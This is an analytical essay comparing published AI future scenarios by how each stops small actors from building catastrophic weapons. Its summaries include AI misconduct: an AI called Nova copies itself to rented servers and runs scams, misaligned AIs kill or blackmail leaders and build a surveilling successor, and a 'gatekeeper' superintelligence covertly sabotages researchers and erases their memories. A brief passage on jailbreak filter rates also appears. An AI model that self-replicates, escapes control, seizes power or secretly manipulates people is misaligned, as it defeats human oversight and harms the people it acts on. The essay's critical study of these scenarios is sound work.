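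In Decentralised Mayhem, the attackers have weaker tools and nobody stops them. A company called OmniAI publishes a capable model with a new kind of protection against tampering, which a research collective breaks in December 2027. Hackers then disable shops, delivery networks and local governments. America, China and the European Union ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's cybersecurity agency becomes a police force with emergency powers. These measures don't remove the copies already online. Small firms have to buy protection from AI companies, and people live in "constant vigilance". Civilisation survives because the attacks are digital and mostly reversible.

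In Licensed Utopia, dozens of countries sign a treaty in 2031 that lets companies build AI up to a capability limit, which members can raise each year by a supermajority vote. Licensed companies must accept audits, on-site inspections and strict security, and pay a 25 per cent AI tax that the members share. The next year, a holdout state tries to steal a model's weights. It fails, but investigators discover that someone has blackmailed two researchers into revealing important algorithms. Members suspend new licences and tighten security. Özcan and colleagues don't say what the holdout does with the algorithms, or how inspectors would find a company that never applied for a licence.

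Sometimes the defector is an AI. In the events that lead to that treaty, a commercial system called Nova copies itself to rented servers in countries that barely enforce their cybercrime laws, and makes about $140,000 through scams. Researchers at a small nonprofit recognise its writing style before the company behind it notices. Later another company, EthosAI, warns that one successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets an AI to ignore its safeguards, could give terrorists a biological weapon. Its filters catch 95 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, there would be a 51 per cent chance that at least one of 14 got through, so EthosAI has good reason to ask governments for a ban.

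### Guardians that watch everyone

The physicist Max Tegmark sketches twelve possible aftermaths of superintelligence in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In one of them, the gatekeeper, people stop defectors by creating a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another, while interfering as little as possible. It watches for anyone who tries to build a rival and starts gently, by spreading the idea that humans should run their own affairs. If researchers persist, it discourages or distracts them. If that fails, it sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their progress from their computers and memories.

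Almost nobody would notice the gatekeeper's policing, though people might notice that technology had stopped advancing beyond a certain point, which Tegmark considers the main drawback. The gatekeeper would stop the forty-person laboratory, but a strict reading of its goal gives it no reason to stop a plague.

Tegmark's protector god has the broader aim of looking after human happiness while preserving people's feeling that they control their own lives. It hides so well that many doubt it exists, and to stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark assumes it has nearly unlimited knowledge and power, so it could presumably stop any attack, but he doesn't explain how anyone could get an AI to use these powers so carefully.

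In Loss of Control, one of the ten endings of Özcan and colleagues' Take-off, misaligned AIs kill or blackmail the world's leaders and build a successor called Descendent, a guardian that nobody wanted. Descendent restricts humans to comfortable safe zones, where they are free as long as they never try to leave. "Surveillance is absolute," and Descendent deals with threats before they can act. This is the most stable order in the ten endings, but only 220 million people remain by 2196.

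The other ending of Take-off, The Cognitive Revolution, is much happier, but AI systems hold much of the same power. They calm public debate, suppress misinformation and help a de facto world government emerge. They also remain in "continued conflict" with rogue AIs that want more computing power, but readers never learn how that conflict is going.

### Futures without a defector

A Bright Winter, in which AI progress stalls, comes close to ruling out the worst attack. Özcan and colleagues write that the "nightmarish scenario of AI generating a novel bioweapon never emerges", because biological models still can't simulate particular mutations accurately and new international protocols have made the supply chain safer. The first reason is an assumption about technology, and the second is a policy. In Take-off, the same writers drop the assumption, and a single careless laboratory is enough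 to make the policy fail.

Two of Tegmark's utopias depend on less visible assumptions. In the libertarian utopia, humans, cyborgs and superintelligent machines respect one another's property and live in separate or mixed zones, with machines of human-level intelligence banned from the human-only ones. Tegmark doubts that this would last, because far more intelligent machines would have little reason to keep respecting human property. In the egalitarian utopia, people have abolished property, robots do the work and anyone may use any design. Tegmark doesn't explain why this society has no superintelligence, and he warns that ordinary technical progress might eventually produce one. A gatekeeper could prevent this, but it would itself be a superintelligence policing the society.

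In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, ran a worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to imagine the year 2045, at least five years after AGI, in a world that was not dystopian and had suffered no major war or other global catastrophe. The organisers asked how AGI had stayed safe and how countries had avoided arms races. But the rules meant that no small actor had yet succeeded in any winning world, however good or bad its safeguards were. An entry could therefore be hopeful, detailed and consistent without showing that its peace would last.

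Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how powerful AI could compress perhaps a century of biological progress into a decade. He says he chose to write about what might go right. He discusses security mainly as a contest between countries, in which a coalition of democracies uses AI to gain an advantage over its rivals and then shares the benefits with those who join. He also worries that people who refuse AI may fall far behind everybody else, but he doesn't treat them as a threat. He doesn't discuss how this world would stop a terrorist.

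His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which retells the story of Aum Shinrikyo, fills much of this gap. It treats an individual with AI help as one of the main dangers, especially in biology. He wants AI companies to train their models to refuse dangerous biological requests and to add separate filters for them. He also supports laws on transparency, screening of DNA orders and better defences against disease. He seems to have left safeguards out of the 2024 essay because he was writing about a different subject, but without them that essay doesn't describe a secure world.

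### The answers side by side

The third column concerns small actors only, since several of these futures deal with rival governments much more thoroughly.

| Future | Who could still cause disaster, and what stops them | How the writer answers | What ordinary people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Owners of old chips; surveillance and AI that avoids some topics | Implied | Surveillance that mostly fights crime |
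| Plan A | Hidden projects and makers of weapons; chip counts, monitored zones, later aligned AI | Described, with some small hidden stocks accepted | Advanced industry only in special zones |
| Multipolar World | Builders with small clusters; auditors might miss them | Raised and left open | Few commercial uses of AI; fear of war |
| Decentralised Mayhem | Hackers with altered models; cyber police and paid defences | Described, and only partly effective | Scams, failed services, security bills |
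| Licensed Utopia | An excluded state, blackmailed staff; inspections and security | Described for theft, not mentioned for unlicensed developers | The strongest models held back until a vote |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Terrorists and rogue AIs; biological defences and friendly AIs | Described for disease, implied for rogue AIs | Disinfection systems; AI that steers debate |
| Loss of Control | Rebels; total surveillance by Descendent | Described in a sentence | They can't leave |
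| Gatekeeper | Builders of a rival AI; hidden monitoring and sabotage | Described | Stalled technology |
| Protector god | Almost anyone; secret intervention | Implied | Apparent good luck |
| A Bright Winter | Hackers; AI defences and a safer biological supply chain | Bioweapons mostly ruled out by assumption | Somewhat more cybercrime |
| Libertarian utopia | Any powerful owner; respect for property | Implied, and doubted by Tegmark | Little, in the human zones |
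| Egalitarian utopia | Anyone who builds a superintelligence; nothing | Raised and left open | Nothing |
| Worldbuilding contest | Varies, but nobody has succeeded by 2045 | Disaster ruled out by the rules | Varies |
| Amodei, 2024 | Small actors don't appear | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Amodei, 2026 | Individuals with AI help; refusals, filters, DNA screening | Described | Some refused requests |

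Three more of the ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations would add little to this question. In Hot War, the danger comes from two armies. In The Agent Economy and Silicon Blackmail, three companies control most advanced AI, and pressure from investors and fear of lawsuits have already limited open models. Neither ending mentions a terrorist. In Silicon Blackmail, the companies themselves defy governments by threatening to withdraw services that whole economies need.

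### When is silence a flaw?

A scenario may leave out enforcement because of its purpose. Britain's Government Office for Science designed the futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* to help officials test policies, so it deliberately left out anything the British government might do. Officials are meant to supply those responses, including any policing, themselves. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also presents its scenarios as a way to test policies, and concludes from them that open models need strong defences against misuse.

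The AI Futures Project meant *AI 2027* to be an accurate forecast. A forecaster can reasonably predict that a government will build a vague and intrusive surveillance system, since governments sometimes do. The team says it does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. It found this ending harder to write than the other because it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. That is a reason for caution about the ending's convenient parts, including the undisturbed peace after 2028.

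AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by contrast, is a recommendation, and it covers hidden chips far more thoroughly. The slowdown ending has one sentence on the missing chips, in which two superintelligences decide that the chips don't matter. For Plan A, largely the same organisation estimated how many chips would be missing, who might have them and how long a secret project would need. The difference suggests that when writers don't say how a defector would be stopped, this often reflects their purpose more than a belief that small actors are harmless.

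Failing to explain how a world stops a defector is a flaw when the writer claims that the world is stable or asks people to build it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes that anyone with a grand plan for AI test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it works. The writer should keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, roughly in the game-theory sense, and explain why if it isn't.

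The team found the test useful on its own work. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI reached a certain level of programming ability, but then realised that much of the technology to verify the deal didn't exist yet. So earlier in the story it added a crash programme to develop that technology. Passing the test isn't enough to make a plan good.

Writers can easily ask the equilibrium question only about the great powers and the leading companies. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, in which each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, have the same weakness if nobody plays a doomsday cult or a breakaway laboratory. One reader of *Scenario Scrutiny* objects that even governments act on ego and whim, and so do small actors.

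The team's other technique, asking "what if?" questions, deals with this better. One example is what happens if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator. Writers could just as easily ask what happens if the forty-person laboratory starts work.

In the slowdown ending, the laboratory would use old chips, so the new ones wouldn't affect it and stopping it would depend entirely on the surveillance system. In Licensed Utopia, inspectors visit companies that hold licences, and the laboratory has none. The safeguards that Amodei describes would stop the founders from misusing his company's service, but the founders have their own copy. The gatekeeper would ruin their work, and they would never know why.

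Plan A tolerates small hidden laboratories. If 1.5 per cent of its 200 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, they could supply 10,000 laboratories with 300 chips each. The team would reply that each laboratory is too slow to matter before aligned AI takes charge. Readers can at least dispute that answer with numbers, though it does little to address the threat from pathogens.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people tend to think an event more likely once they can picture it in detail, and that a scenario writer may become more confident while still being confused about the parts the story skips. Adding a vividly described terrorist to every scenario could therefore make terrorism seem more probable than it is, but it would still show whether the imagined order has any way to respond.

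### What fifteen futures can show

Writers in this sample explain how to restrain governments much more often than how to restrain individuals. When they do explain how a small actor with a truly catastrophic weapon fails, they always include surveillance, with targets ranging from chips, DNA orders and sewage to every person alive. Where they mention no surveillance, they either leave out such a weapon or don't say what stops it. People notice the policing least when a superintelligence does it in secret, which means trusting that the superintelligence works as intended.

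These patterns are suggestive, but the fifteen rows aren't independent. The AI Futures Project produced two of the futures, and Alexander helped write both. The Centre for Future Generations got informal feedback from people who worked on *AI 2027*. Tegmark helped found the institute that ran the contest. The claim about watching has closer to four independent sources: the AI Futures Project, the Centre for Future Generations, Tegmark and Amodei. Even if half of all careful writers could describe a safe world without any watching, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of four chosen at random could.

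These four are not a random sample, either. They are prominent, write in English, and take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, so they may be quicker than other people to imagine monitors and inspectors. The Centre for Future Generations also picked its endings to be varied and thought-provoking, so the number that go badly is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is. The sample is better evidence about what these writers have worked out than about what is possible. A single detailed account of how a free and heavily armed population could live for centuries without any monitoring would overturn the pattern.
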